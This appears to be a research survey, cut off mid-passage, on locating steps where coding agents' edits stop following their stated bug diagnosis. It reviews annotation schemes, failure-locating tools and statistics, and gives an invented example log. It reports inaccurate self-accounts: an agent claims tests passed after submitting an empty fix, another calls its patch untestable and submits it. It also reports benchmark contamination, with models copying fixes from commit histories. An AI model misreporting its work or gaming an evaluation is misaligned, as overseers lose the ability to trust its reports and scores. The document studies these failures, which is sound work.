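# Where a coding agent's edits depart from its own diagnosis: step-level analysis of trajectories

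## What a coding agent's log records and what counts as a divergence

A coding agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it search files, edit them and run commands in a code repository. It runs until it submits a change or reaches a step limit. When the task is a bug report, the agent often writes down a suspected cause, which is its stated diagnosis. The code it writes afterwards does not always follow from that diagnosis. For example, an agent may write that a function returns an old value because nothing clears a cache, and then submit a patch that does not change the caching code.

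Researchers read the agent's log step by step to find where its edits depart from its diagnosis. The location matters for improving agents because an agent that misread the bug needed better evidence about the code, whereas an agent that found the cause and then fixed something else already had that evidence.

### The loop and the text it leaves behind

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and the history so far, and writes a piece of reasoning and an action, such as a search or an edit. The program around the model, known as the scaffold, carries out the action and adds the output to the history, and the model goes again. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define the log of such a run, its trajectory, as a sequence of triples

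(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)

where t is the thought, a the action and r the result of that action. Each triple is one step. Real runs have many of them. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran the scaffold mini-swe-agent 1,200 times on bug-fixing tasks, with a cap of 100 steps, and the average run took 61.

Scaffolds differ in what they record. According to *TrajMark* (2026), SWE-agent takes its actions as text commands, while OpenHands stores every interaction as a typed event. Bouzenia and Pradel had to write a separate parser for each of the three agents they studied. Two of the agents kept thought, action and result in separate fields. For the third, AutoCodeRover, the parser searched for tool names and treated any text before a tool call as the thought. The parser therefore partly determines what counts as a thought,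 and a diagnosis that seems to be missing from a log may have been lost in parsing.

For reasoning text, some scaffolds record only a brief thought next to each action. Reasoning models also produce a much longer native chain of thought before they act. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded this chain of thought for 400 runs of four open-weight models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, and found that it averaged 24,784 tokens per run. They counted 191 checkable claims about the task per run, but only 2.3% of them, about four, diagnosed the problem by saying where the existing code falls short of what the task requires.

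Wang and colleagues excluded commercial models because these typically do not expose their native chain of thought. The companies themselves can read it, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes a passage from GPT-5.2's. If a commercial model moves from one suspected cause to another in its hidden reasoning and records only a short thought, an outside reader of the log will see that the diagnosis changed but not why. Wang and colleagues also point out that even the full chain of thought may not be a faithful account of what the model computes.

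### How a benchmark decides that a run failed

Most studies of coding agents take their tasks from SWE-bench or one of its successors. Each SWE-bench problem pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change the developers made to resolve it, called the reference patch. A run counts as resolved only if the agent's code passes every test in two sets, one that failed on the old code and one that already passed and is used to check that other features still work. The agent sees neither set, although it can run any tests already in the repository. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that engineers screened in 2024, and SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer tasks, 731 of which are public.

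Both have serious flaws. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. It found material faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require an implementation detail that the issue does not specify. The tests for one problem in the pylint project import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue does not describe. The 138 problems are not a representative sample of the benchmark, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. But a strong agent's failed runs are concentrated in these problems, so they strongly affect the results of any study of failures.

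The same audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, the reference patch or exact wording from the problem statement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI now marks its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, as "Flawed".

OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspect tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. A review by investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). A review by software engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's own estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a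 separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The two audits need not conflict, because OpenAI also counts tasks as broken if their tests are too lax.

The label "failed run" is therefore imperfect, because a run can fail even when the agent found the cause, kept to that diagnosis and wrote a working fix. An annotator who knows that such a run failed and must name the step that went wrong may well mark a step that contains no error.

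The "resolved" label is no more reliable. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit most often reported tests that check too little, in 9.4% of the benchmark, and such tests let incomplete fixes pass. Wang and colleagues describe a resolved run on the browser project qutebrowser in which the agent left a required feature switched off. Only a test that the benchmark's software never runs would have caught the error. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A model that copies or remembers the fix can submit the right edit despite a wrong diagnosis, which would be a divergence in a run that the benchmark counts as a success.

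Repeated runs partly guard against faulty tests. Shen and colleagues ran each of 150 tasks eight times and studied failures only on the 21 tasks that the agent resolved in two to six runs. This rule screens out tasks that no submission can pass, but it keeps those whose tests reject some correct fixes and accept others. It also excludes 129 tasks, including 77 that the agent resolved every time and 28 that it never resolved.

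### Three forms of divergence

An agent may consider several causes before it settles on one. A cause is a hypothesis as long as the agent treats it as tentative, and trying a hypothesis and then dropping it is ordinary debugging. The annotators in *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failed coding runs, follow a similar rule. They mark an error only when the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is exploring several hypotheses, even if some of them are wrong.

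A divergence is a step at which the agent's edits stop following from its latest stated diagnosis. It can take three forms. The agent may drop the diagnosis, naming a cause but never acting on it in an edit, even though nothing in the log refutes it. It may revise the diagnosis silently, basing later thoughts or edits on a different cause without announcing or justifying the change. Or it may contradict a diagnosis it has neither withdrawn nor replaced, by making an edit that fits only if that diagnosis is false, such as rewriting a function it has just called correct.

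Three other things can look like a divergence in a failed run. The first is a wrong diagnosis that the agent implements faithfully, so its edits still match its statement. The second is an announced revision, in which the agent changes its diagnosis and gives a reason, typically a test result. The third is a slip, which is an error in the edit itself, such as a misspelled name, in code that was clearly meant to carry out the diagnosis.

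Identifying a divergence requires the agent's log, because the reference patch shows only how the developers fixed the problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares the patches of top-performing agents with the developers' fixes on 12 short tasks that no agent had solved. The agents found the right file every time, but in 10 cases they misjudged the level or the scope of the fix. In one, from the plotting library matplotlib, the resolution of a figure doubled whenever a program reloaded it from a saved copy. The agent changed four files of display code, while the developers changed three lines of the code that saves the figure. The agent's edits diverged from its diagnosis if it had written that the saving code was at fault, but not if it had blamed the display code.

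The same applies to the errors that *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) defines by comparing patches with the developers' fix. One category covers patches that make only part of the required change, such as repairing one of two places where the code mishandles an empty value. Such a patch counts as a dropped diagnosis only if the model's diagnosis had included both places.

### A constructed log

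The log below is an invented example. The task is to fix an issue in a small bookkeeping library: "Totals are wrong after I add an entry or import a file."

| Step | Thought | Action and result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduce the problem first. | Asks for the total, adds an entry of 50, asks again. Both answers are 100. | None |
| 2 | The new amount may be text, so the sum skips it. | Edits `add` to convert amounts to numbers and reruns the script. Still 100. | Wrong hypothesis, faithfully implemented |
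| 3 | It was a number already, so that guess was wrong. | Undoes the edit and reads the code. `total` saves its answer, `add` never clears it, and `import_csv` stops one row early. | Announced revision |
| 4 | `total` is correct. `add` must clear the saved figure, and `import_csv` must read the last row. | Reads the existing tests. One requires `total` to reuse the saved figure while nothing has changed. | Diagnosis stated for the last time |
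| 5 | Clear the figure in `add`. | Edits `add` but misspells the variable. Still 100. | Slip |
| 6 | Still 100. `total` should add everything up afresh. | Edits `total` so that it ignores the saved figure. Now 150. | Edit contradicts the diagnosis |
| 7 | Run the existing tests. | The test from step 4 fails. | None |
| 8 | The test must be loading an old ledger file. | Edits `load` to reopen the file each time. The test still fails. | Silent revision |
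| 9 | The reported problem is gone. | Reruns the script from step 1. It prints 150. | None |
| 10 | Submit. | Submits the patch with `import_csv` unchanged. | Half of the diagnosis dropped |

The run fails on both sets of tests: an imported file still loses its last row, and `total` no longer reuses its saved figure.

The misspelled variable at step 5 leads to a divergence but is not one itself. Had the agent spelled it correctly, the script would have printed 150 and the agent would have had no reason to touch `total`. Two careful annotators might disagree about step 6. In its thought, the agent proposes a remedy but names no new cause, so the diagnosis from step 4 still stands and the edit contradicts it. An annotator who reads the same thought as "the fault lies in `total` after all" would call the step a silent revision. Step 8 is more clearly a silent revision, because the agent blames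 a new cause, an old file on disk, without explaining why it abandoned the previous one.

It is hard to say when the agent dropped the `import_csv` half, because no edit touches it and the agent could have returned to it at any point before submitting. The label is therefore at step 10, the submission, although the omission began as soon as the agent moved on from `add`.

It is also unclear which step to call the point where the run went wrong. The agent last states its diagnosis at step 4 and first edits against it at step 6. A third candidate is the last recoverable step, which can't be identified just by reading the log. Shen and colleagues find it by restarting the agent many times from a given step and measuring the share of continuations that end in a resolved run. That share is the step's prefix value. They place the point of no return at the first step after which the one-sided 95%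 upper confidence bound on the prefix value stays below 0.15.

Suppose that 7 of 24 continuations from the end of step 8 succeed, because some of them respond to the failing test by undoing the edit to `total`. Suppose also that none of 24 succeeds from the end of step 9, where the history already contains the statement that the problem is gone. The upper bound on the success rate from step 9 is then about 0.10, so step 9 is the point of no return and step 8 is the last recoverable step. That is two steps after the first conflicting edit and four after the diagnosis.

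### What existing datasets label

Searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no dataset that directly labels divergence between diagnosis and edit, but they did not cover the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere. Other papers use the word "divergence" differently. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), it is the point where a resolved and an unresolved run of the same issue begin to differ. Bouzenia and Pradel apply it when a thought follows a different line of reasoning from the previous one.

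The nearest match is the corpus in Wei (2026), *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, where the agent has to declare each causal hypothesis as it adopts it. The corpus holds 904 runs, 876 of which contain declarations, for a total of 4,464. A model judged how 50 of the resulting stretches ended. In 20, another hypothesis superseded the old one, in 9 the evidence refuted it, and 18 ended with the run. Agents may therefore often change hypotheses without having ruled the old one out, though 50 stretches and one model's judgement are thin support. The labels cover how hypotheses succeed one another and whether each was a sound direction. Because the protocol makes the agent declare every change, the corpus is poorly suited to counting undeclared changes.

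Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system called RETRACE in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*. RETRACE first uses the issue and the log, but not the patch, to reconstruct the repair that the agent's reasoning was leading to. It then uses the patch, but not the issue, to infer what problem the patch appears to solve. Finally, it compares that problem with the issue and checks whether the patch carries out the intended repair. This last check is close to a test for divergence, but it judges a finished patch and does not identify the step at which the conflict arose. The intended repair is also a model's reconstruction, which may be tidier than anything the agent wrote.

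Other studies label the first serious error in a run and its type. *CodeTracer* (2026), for instance, has one label for incorrect hypotheses and another for edits in the wrong place. Neither fits step 6 of the constructed log, where the hypothesis was right but the edit contradicted it. *From Plan to Action* (2026) measures whether an agent follows the phases its scaffold prescribes, such as reproducing the bug, patching and validating. An agent can complete these phases in order and still patch the wrong thing.

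Bouzenia and Pradel labelled about 14,000 pairs of log entries, some of them for whether an action agrees with a thought. They compared only entries within one step or in neighbouring steps, because links over longer distances are hard to label consistently. In the constructed log, the edit at step 6 fully agrees with the thought at that step but contradicts a statement made two steps earlier.

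## Labelling whether each action follows from the thought before it

The simplest way to find a divergence is to check, at each step of the log, whether the action carries out the thought beside it. Bouzenia and Pradel did this for 120 trajectories, 40 from each of three agents. RepairAgent, which ran on GPT-3.5, has to run the tests after every fix it proposes. OpenHands tends to explore the code first and later writes tests that reproduce the issue. AutoCodeRover searches for the faulty code, writes a patch and stops without testing it.

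### Five kinds of link

The 120 logs contain 2,822 steps. Bouzenia and Pradel compared the thought with the action within each step. They made four more comparisons between neighbouring steps: thought with next thought, action with next action, result with next thought, and result with next action. The last step of a run has no successor, so the total is 2,822 + 4 × (2,822 − 120) = 13,630 pairs, which fits the paper's figure of about 14,000.

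They labelled the pairs without a fixed list, naming the relationships they found as they read and settling doubtful cases by discussion. Six of the resulting labels could be relevant to whether an agent kept to its diagnosis.

| Label | What it compares | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Thought and action in one step | The action follows logically from the thought | The agent plans to inspect the uses of a function, then searches for calls to it |
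| Misalignment | Thought and action in one step | The action does not reflect the thought | The agent plans to write a fix, then reads documentation |
| Thought divergence | Thought and next thought | The second thought turns to something different | The agent is looking for the bug, then decides to suggest a fix |
| Contradiction | Thought and next thought | The second thought conflicts with the first | The agent blames function A, then function B because of the stack trace |
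| Misinterpretation | Result and next thought | The agent misreads the result | A test fails, and the agent concludes that it has fixed the bug |
| No influence | Result and next thought or action | The result has little or no effect on what follows | A search returns new results, and the agent moves on without using them |

None of these labels isolates the steps where edits stop following from a diagnosis. Thought divergence mostly covers changes of activity. In one OpenHands run on the web framework Django, the agent spent six steps reading the code of a form field, then switched to reproducing the issue at step 7. Bouzenia and Pradel count this as a thought divergence and consider it helpful because it ended the repetitive reading. The agent could have made this switch without changing its view of the cause.

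The "contradiction" label comes closer, since it can involve two incompatible causes, but it doesn't distinguish an unexplained switch between causes from a revision the agent explains. In the paper's example of a contradiction, the agent sensibly revises its diagnosis to blame function B, citing a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error) as its reason.

### How often actions departed from thoughts

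The table gives the share of pairs with each label, in percent.

| Agent and outcome | Misalignment | Contradiction | Thought divergence | Misinterpretation | No influence on next thought | No influence on next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, successful | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| RepairAgent, failed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| OpenHands, successful | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
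| OpenHands, failed | 3.5 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| AutoCodeRover, successful | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 21.7 |
| AutoCodeRover, failed | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.2 |

Misalignment is rare in every agent's runs, but more common in the failed ones. The same is true of results that had no influence on the next action. The other labels are less consistent. Bouzenia and Pradel write that misinterpretation is more frequent in failed runs, but their figures show the opposite for RepairAgent, and they found no misinterpretation for AutoCodeRover.

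The misalignment percentages represent only about 65 misaligned steps in the whole dataset. This estimate comes from multiplying each agent's number of steps by its misalignment rate. The average run took 34 steps for RepairAgent, 29 for OpenHands and 6 for AutoCodeRover, so 40 runs of each give roughly 1,360, 1,160 and 240 pairs of thought and action. The overall misalignment rates were 1.4%, 3.2% and 3.7%, respectively.

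The successful runs account for only about three of them. RepairAgent's ten successful runs averaged 22 steps, so 0.8% of their steps is about two. OpenHands' overall rates are so close to its rates for failed runs that successful runs can have supplied only about a tenth of its steps, and 1.0% of those is about one. AutoCodeRover's 0% is based on around 55 steps.

If the successful runs had the same rates as the failed ones, they would have contained about ten misaligned steps. The chance of seeing three or fewer would then be roughly 1% if misalignments were independent. They probably are not, since a confused agent may make several in one run, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The link between misalignment and failure is likely real, but these data are not enough to estimate its size precisely for any one agent.

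### Longer runs have more chances to contain a misalignment

Bouzenia and Pradel also compare whole runs. Only 1 of the 10 successful RepairAgent runs contained a misalignment, against 12 of the 30 failed ones. The failed runs were also nearly twice as long, at 40 steps on average, which may partly explain why this contrast looks much bigger than 0.8% against 1.4%.

Suppose that every step has the same probability p of being misaligned, whatever the outcome of the run. The chance that a run of n steps contains at least one misalignment is

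1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At RepairAgent's overall rate of p = 0.014, a run of 22 steps has a 27% chance of containing at least one misalignment, and a run of 40 steps has a 43% chance. If misalignment were unrelated to failure, we would expect 2.7 of the 10 successful runs and 12.9 of the 30 failed runs to contain one. The actual counts were 1 and 12. A count of 1 or 0 among the successful runs would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

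The calculation is approximate because it treats steps as independent and gives every run its group's average length. Fisher's exact test, which ignores length, doesn't clearly support the contrast either, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). The per-run figures therefore add almost nothing to the per-step rates, which do not automatically increase with run length.

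Adjusting for run length can remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate, because a misalignment that sends the agent off course also makes the run longer. Bouzenia and Pradel describe one run that a misalignment lengthened in this way.

### An empty fix in Compress_13

Compress_13 is a bug in a Java library for handling compressed files. RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and was trying to refine it. At step 5 it wrote that the fix had succeeded and all tests had passed, but the fix it submitted for testing in that step was empty. At step 6 it wrote that its previous fixes had not worked. The correct patch was already available at this point, according to Bouzenia and Pradel, but the agent continued until step 38.

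The case carries two labels. Step 5 is labelled a misalignment because the agent had already worked out a repair but made an empty edit. The thoughts at steps 5 and 6 are labelled a contradiction because they contradict each other on whether the fix worked. Neither label involves a new cause. The empty edit was a slip, comparable to the misspelled variable in the constructed log, and the agent lost up to 32 steps because of it.

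RepairAgent made a related mistake on a bug called Cli_11. At step 6 it received a message that its last fix was empty. Instead of supplying a fix, it began analysing the code to change empty function arguments. Bouzenia and Pradel label this a misinterpretation. The agent did move to a different repair here, but because it had misread an error message about its own output, not because it had learned anything about the bug.

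Such slips are easy to prevent. Bouzenia and Pradel recommend that agents explicitly check that each action matches the thought before it, and even a simple rule against empty patches would have stopped the error in Compress_13. They also state in their summary that a single misalignment can cause a run to fail. Their study cannot establish this in general, because they acknowledge elsewhere that their correlations do not show causes and, unlike annotators who mark a run's decisive step, they did not judge which error caused each failure.

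### Contradictions across many steps

Bouzenia and Pradel compare only neighbouring steps, so they cannot detect when an agent contradicts a diagnosis it wrote much earlier. Suppose an agent writes at step 5 that a parser drops the last field of each record. It then reads the parser's tests, follows the records into the code that prints reports, notices a gap in the printed table and, at step 30, decides to fill the gap with a blank. The edit at step 30 carries out that decision, and each thought in between follows from the one before, so every pair can receive a favourable label even though the agent never fixed the parser.

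All three divergences in the constructed log would likewise count as aligned, because each action does what the thought beside it proposes.

A 34-step run contains 595 pairs of a thought with an action in the same or a later step, and the study labels 34 of them, or 6%. Labelling the rest would be impractical, but most are irrelevant to divergence. Proposed fixes made up 23% of the actions across the three agents, so a run of this length has about eight. An annotator could mark every stated diagnosis and then compare each fix with the latest diagnosis before it, though deciding which thoughts state a diagnosis is the hard part.

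Vague thoughts are also a problem because almost any edit is consistent with them. RepairAgent often repeated that the previous fix had failed and that it needed a new one, without saying why the fix had failed. The very high alignment, between 96% and 99% of pairs for every agent, may therefore partly reflect thoughts that committed the agent to little. In failed RepairAgent runs, 9.8% of thoughts merely repeated the previous one, against 5.2% in successful runs, so the thoughts were less informative in the failed runs, where a reader would most want to know what the agent believed.

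The paper gives no agreement figure for the labels, although the authors mention checking agreement in their discussion of limitations. The omission matters more for a rare label like misalignment. If two annotators disagreed on just 1% of steps, that would be 28 steps, nearly half the number of misalignments in the dataset.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5 was already dated when the paper appeared in 2025, and Bouzenia and Pradel blame it for many of RepairAgent's trivial errors. They suggest that misalignment could be less common with newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which review their own reasoning. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often current agents act against their thoughts.

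Reasoning before acting does not remove such mismatches entirely. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 200 runs in which gpt-oss-20b, a newer open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, moved through a simple grid world. In three examples picked from 3,194 decisions, the model correctly wrote that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction, walking into the wall. The examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens, and choosing a direction on a grid is much simpler than editing code.

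### Tagging single statements

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) label what each statement does instead of how two statements are related. Their taxonomy, Act-ONOMY, has 10 broad actions, such as reasoning, evaluating and executing, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 fine categories. They derived it from descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers. A language model goes through the log turn by turn, picks out passages in the thought and the action, tags each one at all three levels, and quotes the exact words that support the tag.

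Gao and colleagues first compared two runs of SWE-agent on SWE-bench tasks, one resolved and one not. In the failed run, on Django, the agent searched in two wrong places before it found the right file and patched it. In its last turn, it said that it had applied the changes successfully and that it would be prudent to test them, then explained that it could not run a Django server, and submitted. The researchers call this pattern "submit anyway, without verifying" and present it as a possible sign of failure.

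To see whether the pattern recurs, they applied 2,289 tags to 32 public SWE-agent trajectories, 16 resolved and 16 unresolved. In 4 of the unresolved runs and 1 of the resolved runs, the agent acknowledged that it could not know or check something and then submitted. If the pattern were equally common in both groups, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. Agents checked their work against an expected result at some point in 10 resolved runs and 7 unresolved runs, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

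The difference was clearer for reflection tags, which mark passages where the agent examines its own earlier behaviour. They made up 9.5% of the tags in the last three turns of unresolved runs and 2.8% in resolved runs, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points. Over whole runs, the two groups were nearly equal. Late reflection may be a symptom of trouble, since an agent whose patch has just failed has more to reflect on. Gao and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory.

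The count of four against one also depends on the least reliable tags, the fine categories, because one of them, "Recognize knowledge boundary", defines the pattern. When people tagged the same 90 quotes, they agreed well on the ten broad actions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa fell to 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for the fine categories, where they chose the same tag for only 30% of the quotes.

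Three language models agreed with one another much better on fine categories, with a kappa of about 0.65 on one set of runs and 0.68 on another. But when Gao and colleagues compared each model with a human annotator on 36 quotes, kappa was between 0.27 and 0.33. The models may interpret text in similar ways that differ from how people do. If so, their agreement is poor evidence that the tags are right.

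The tags also record what the agent says, whether or not it is true. In the failed run, the knowledge-boundary tag records the agent's claim that it could not test its patch. The agent probably could have, because most of Django's tests do not need a running server.

An agent that says it ought to test a patch and then submits it untested has departed from its stated plan. Its edit may still follow exactly from its diagnosis, and the diagnosis may even be right. The pattern is therefore only indirectly relevant to divergence between diagnosis and edit, because skipping the test removes a chance to discover a mismatch before the run ends.

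Act-ONOMY could be more useful for finding where an agent states its diagnosis. In a run on the Python checker pylint, Gao and colleagues use the tags to identify the turns where the agent confirmed the bug, tried another approach and found the root cause (turn 9). An annotator could take turn 9 as the stated diagnosis and compare every later edit with it. The tags do not show whether an edit agrees with an earlier statement, because each tag describes a single passage.

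## Marking the decisive step in a failed run

Labels for single steps do not show which error caused the run to fail. A log may contain several mismatched actions that the agent soon repaired and one wrong assumption that it never revisited. Some researchers therefore have annotators read each failed run as a whole and name its decisive step, the earliest step they consider responsible for the failure. This helps locate divergence only if the annotators also record whether the agent's edits no longer followed from its diagnosis at that step.

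### Rules for a repeatable label

*TrajAudit* treats a run as a sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). It counts step t as a decisive error if the run would succeed with a different action at t, the same steps before it, and optimal actions after it. The annotators label the earliest such step.

Taken literally, this condition covers almost any step. An agent fixing a bug can usually undo its edits, so a run that continued optimally after step 1 would nearly always succeed. Step 1 would then be decisive in almost every failed run. The annotators' written guideline avoids this problem because the word "corrected" presupposes that the step contains an error. Which step is decisive therefore depends mostly on the rules for what counts as an error. An error can be in the reasoning, such as a flawed plan or a wrong inference, or in the execution, when the reasoning is right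 but the implementation is faulty. A wrong hypothesis does not count as an error until the agent commits to it.

In the guideline's example, the agent decides at step 3 that a loop has an off-by-one error, and changes the loop's boundary. The actual cause is an uninitialised variable in the same function. The annotators would mark step 3, but the edit does not diverge from the agent's diagnosis, because it follows from that wrong diagnosis.

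The resulting dataset, RootSE, contains 93 failed runs with more than 4,500 steps in total. The runs come from SWE-agent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover on SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro. Two annotators, each with three years of software development experience, labelled every run separately and justified each choice. They then discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained.

Before the discussion, Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.78. They would seldom pick the same step by chance in runs that average 51 steps, so this kappa implies that they named different steps in about 20 of the 93 runs.

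These runs were also unusually clear. The researchers started with over 500 and kept only those in which they could attribute the failure to a single decisive step rather than to a vague task description or a misaligned test. This filter removes many failures caused by faulty benchmarks, but also runs in which several errors combined, so agreement on ordinary failures would probably be lower.

*TrajAudit* sorts errors by phase of work, and the two largest groups are code implementation (29.0%) and problem analysis (21.5%). It does not report how the errors divide between reasoning and execution. That split cannot be inferred from the phases, because an agent that forgets its diagnosis while writing code makes a reasoning error in the implementation phase.

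### Automatic locators

A program that could find the decisive step would let researchers study thousands of runs. The simplest approach is to give a language model the whole log and ask it to identify the step. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this matched the annotators' label in 26.9% of the RootSE runs, compared with 5.4% for picking a step at random. Having the model judge one step after another did about as well (26.2%), and a binary search through the log did worse (16.5%).

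Without the reference patch, the locator that *TrajAudit* introduces reached 50.9% accuracy and came within three steps of the label in 65.2% of runs. Giving it the patch raised accuracy to 56.6%. The locator first uses the failing test to estimate which phase of the work went wrong. It then hides most tool output, which makes up about three quarters of the text in these logs, but keeps patches and short outputs that contain words such as "error". A model reads the rest and can reopen any hidden output.

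The locator was better at explaining a failure than at finding the decisive step. Its explanation matched the annotators' in 71.0% of runs, but in at least a fifth of runs it gave the right explanation and the wrong step. For the model that read the whole log, this happened in at least a third of runs. The same model wrote and graded the explanations, so the grading may have been lenient. A locator that often gets the step wrong is of limited use for finding where edits depart from the diagnosis, because the order of events matters. If its answer is a few steps off, a reader cannot tell whether the agent edited the wrong code before or after it changed its diagnosis.

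### Tracing a chain of errors backwards

The annotators for *CodeTracer* work backward from the output of the failing test. They find the step that produced the error and ask which earlier decision led to it. They repeat the question until the preceding steps contain no error, or until the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions. The earliest step in this chain is the error-critical step. They assign it one of six types: a problem with the environment, a failure to resolve dependencies, an edit in the wrong place, an incorrect hypothesis, a misread verification result or an unproductive loop.

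They also assign every step to a stage: checking the environment, installing dependencies, inspecting and debugging, patching, or verifying. In successful runs, they mark redundant steps and the attempts the agent later reverted.

The runs come from five benchmarks, four scaffolds and five models. The researchers began with 7,936 runs and kept 3,326 after removing those with timeouts, incomplete logs or broken environments, as well as successful runs of fewer than ten steps. The paper later describes a pool of 4,354 annotated runs but doesn't explain the difference. A second annotator independently labeled 15% of the runs, and agreement on the error-critical step was 0.73 (kappa).

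In the constructed log, tracing backward from the failing test of `total` leads through the contradictory edit at step 6 to the misspelled variable at step 5. Surprisingly, this makes the misspelling the decisive step and the contradictory edit only an intermediate one.

The lost row in imported files is harder to trace. The fault was in the original code and the agent never edited `import_csv`, so no step introduced the error. The procedure searches for a harmful action, but here the agent failed to act on its diagnosis.

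The paper also scores locators against all the steps that annotators marked as incorrect in a run. The measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that annotators had marked with the share of marked steps that the locator flagged. Three models reading raw logs scored between 16% and 19%. With the CodeTracer tool, which arranges the log as a tree and separates steps that only gather information from steps that change something, they scored between 46% and 48%. The best of them, GPT-5, found about half of the marked steps, but more than half of the steps it flagged were ones annotators had not marked.

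*CodeTracer* describes an "evidence-to-action gap", in which agents find relevant information but fail to turn it into correct changes. This sounds close to divergence. Ineffective steps rose from 22% of all steps in solved runs to 40% in unsolved ones, while correct changes fell from 30% to 21%. Useful exploration declined only mildly, according to the paper.

The three categories cover all steps, so useful exploration must have fallen from about 48% to 39%, the same nine-point drop as correct changes. Correct changes fell more in proportion, by about 30% against 19% for useful exploration, so the gap may be real, but it is smaller than the description suggests. The labels also don't record whether the agent had stated a diagnosis, and an agent can open the right file without understanding what is wrong with it.

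### When errors begin and when they show

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) marks three points in each failed run instead of one. The first is the decisive error, which determines the failure even if smaller errors came before it. The second is lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovers. The third is the first visible sign of the error, if there is one.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository had no effect and printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. Zhao and colleagues place the decisive error there. They put lock-in at step 6, when the agent began building the site in the wrong directory. The first visible sign came at step 23, when Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

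Their data are 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, with seven models in three scaffolds. Of the runs, 1,184 failed. Many of the tasks are not bug reports, so the agent is often wrong about its environment rather than about the cause of a defect. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer the newest. The two studies' samples are not independent, because 71.4% of these data come from the runs published with *CodeTracer*.

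The median failed run had 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign of failure at about step 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that signs of failure typically appear around ten steps after the decisive error.

That delay appears to be the difference between two medians, which can be quite different from the median delay within a run. The same subtraction for lock-in gives five steps, but when Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in each run, the median was one step. The decisive error left the agent no steps for recovery in 39.1% of failed runs and more than ten in 239 runs.

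They also classified what set off each decisive error.

| Trigger | Meaning | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the field, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
| Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Capability limitation | Chooses a reasonable strategy but carries it out wrongly | 8.8% |
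| Environment blocker | Fails because of an outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| Output misreading | Misinterprets command output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal | Continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Premature action | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

False premise, specification neglect, output misreading, ignored signal and premature action together make up 57.9%. Zhao and colleagues call these epistemic errors, in which the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. They were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares ranging from 44% to 80%.

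They separately recorded what the agent mostly did after lock-in. In 24% of failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong cause. Those runs account for 39% of all steps after lock-in. Many of these repairs may have been consistent with the agent's mistaken diagnosis, so this figure does not measure divergence either.

### One published run under three sets of rules

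Zhao and colleagues show part of a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the mini-swe-agent scaffold, had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared` and give a group of users access to it. At step 1, the agent tried to create the directory with `sudo`, which runs commands as administrator, and got an error that `sudo` was not found, which means only that the program was missing.

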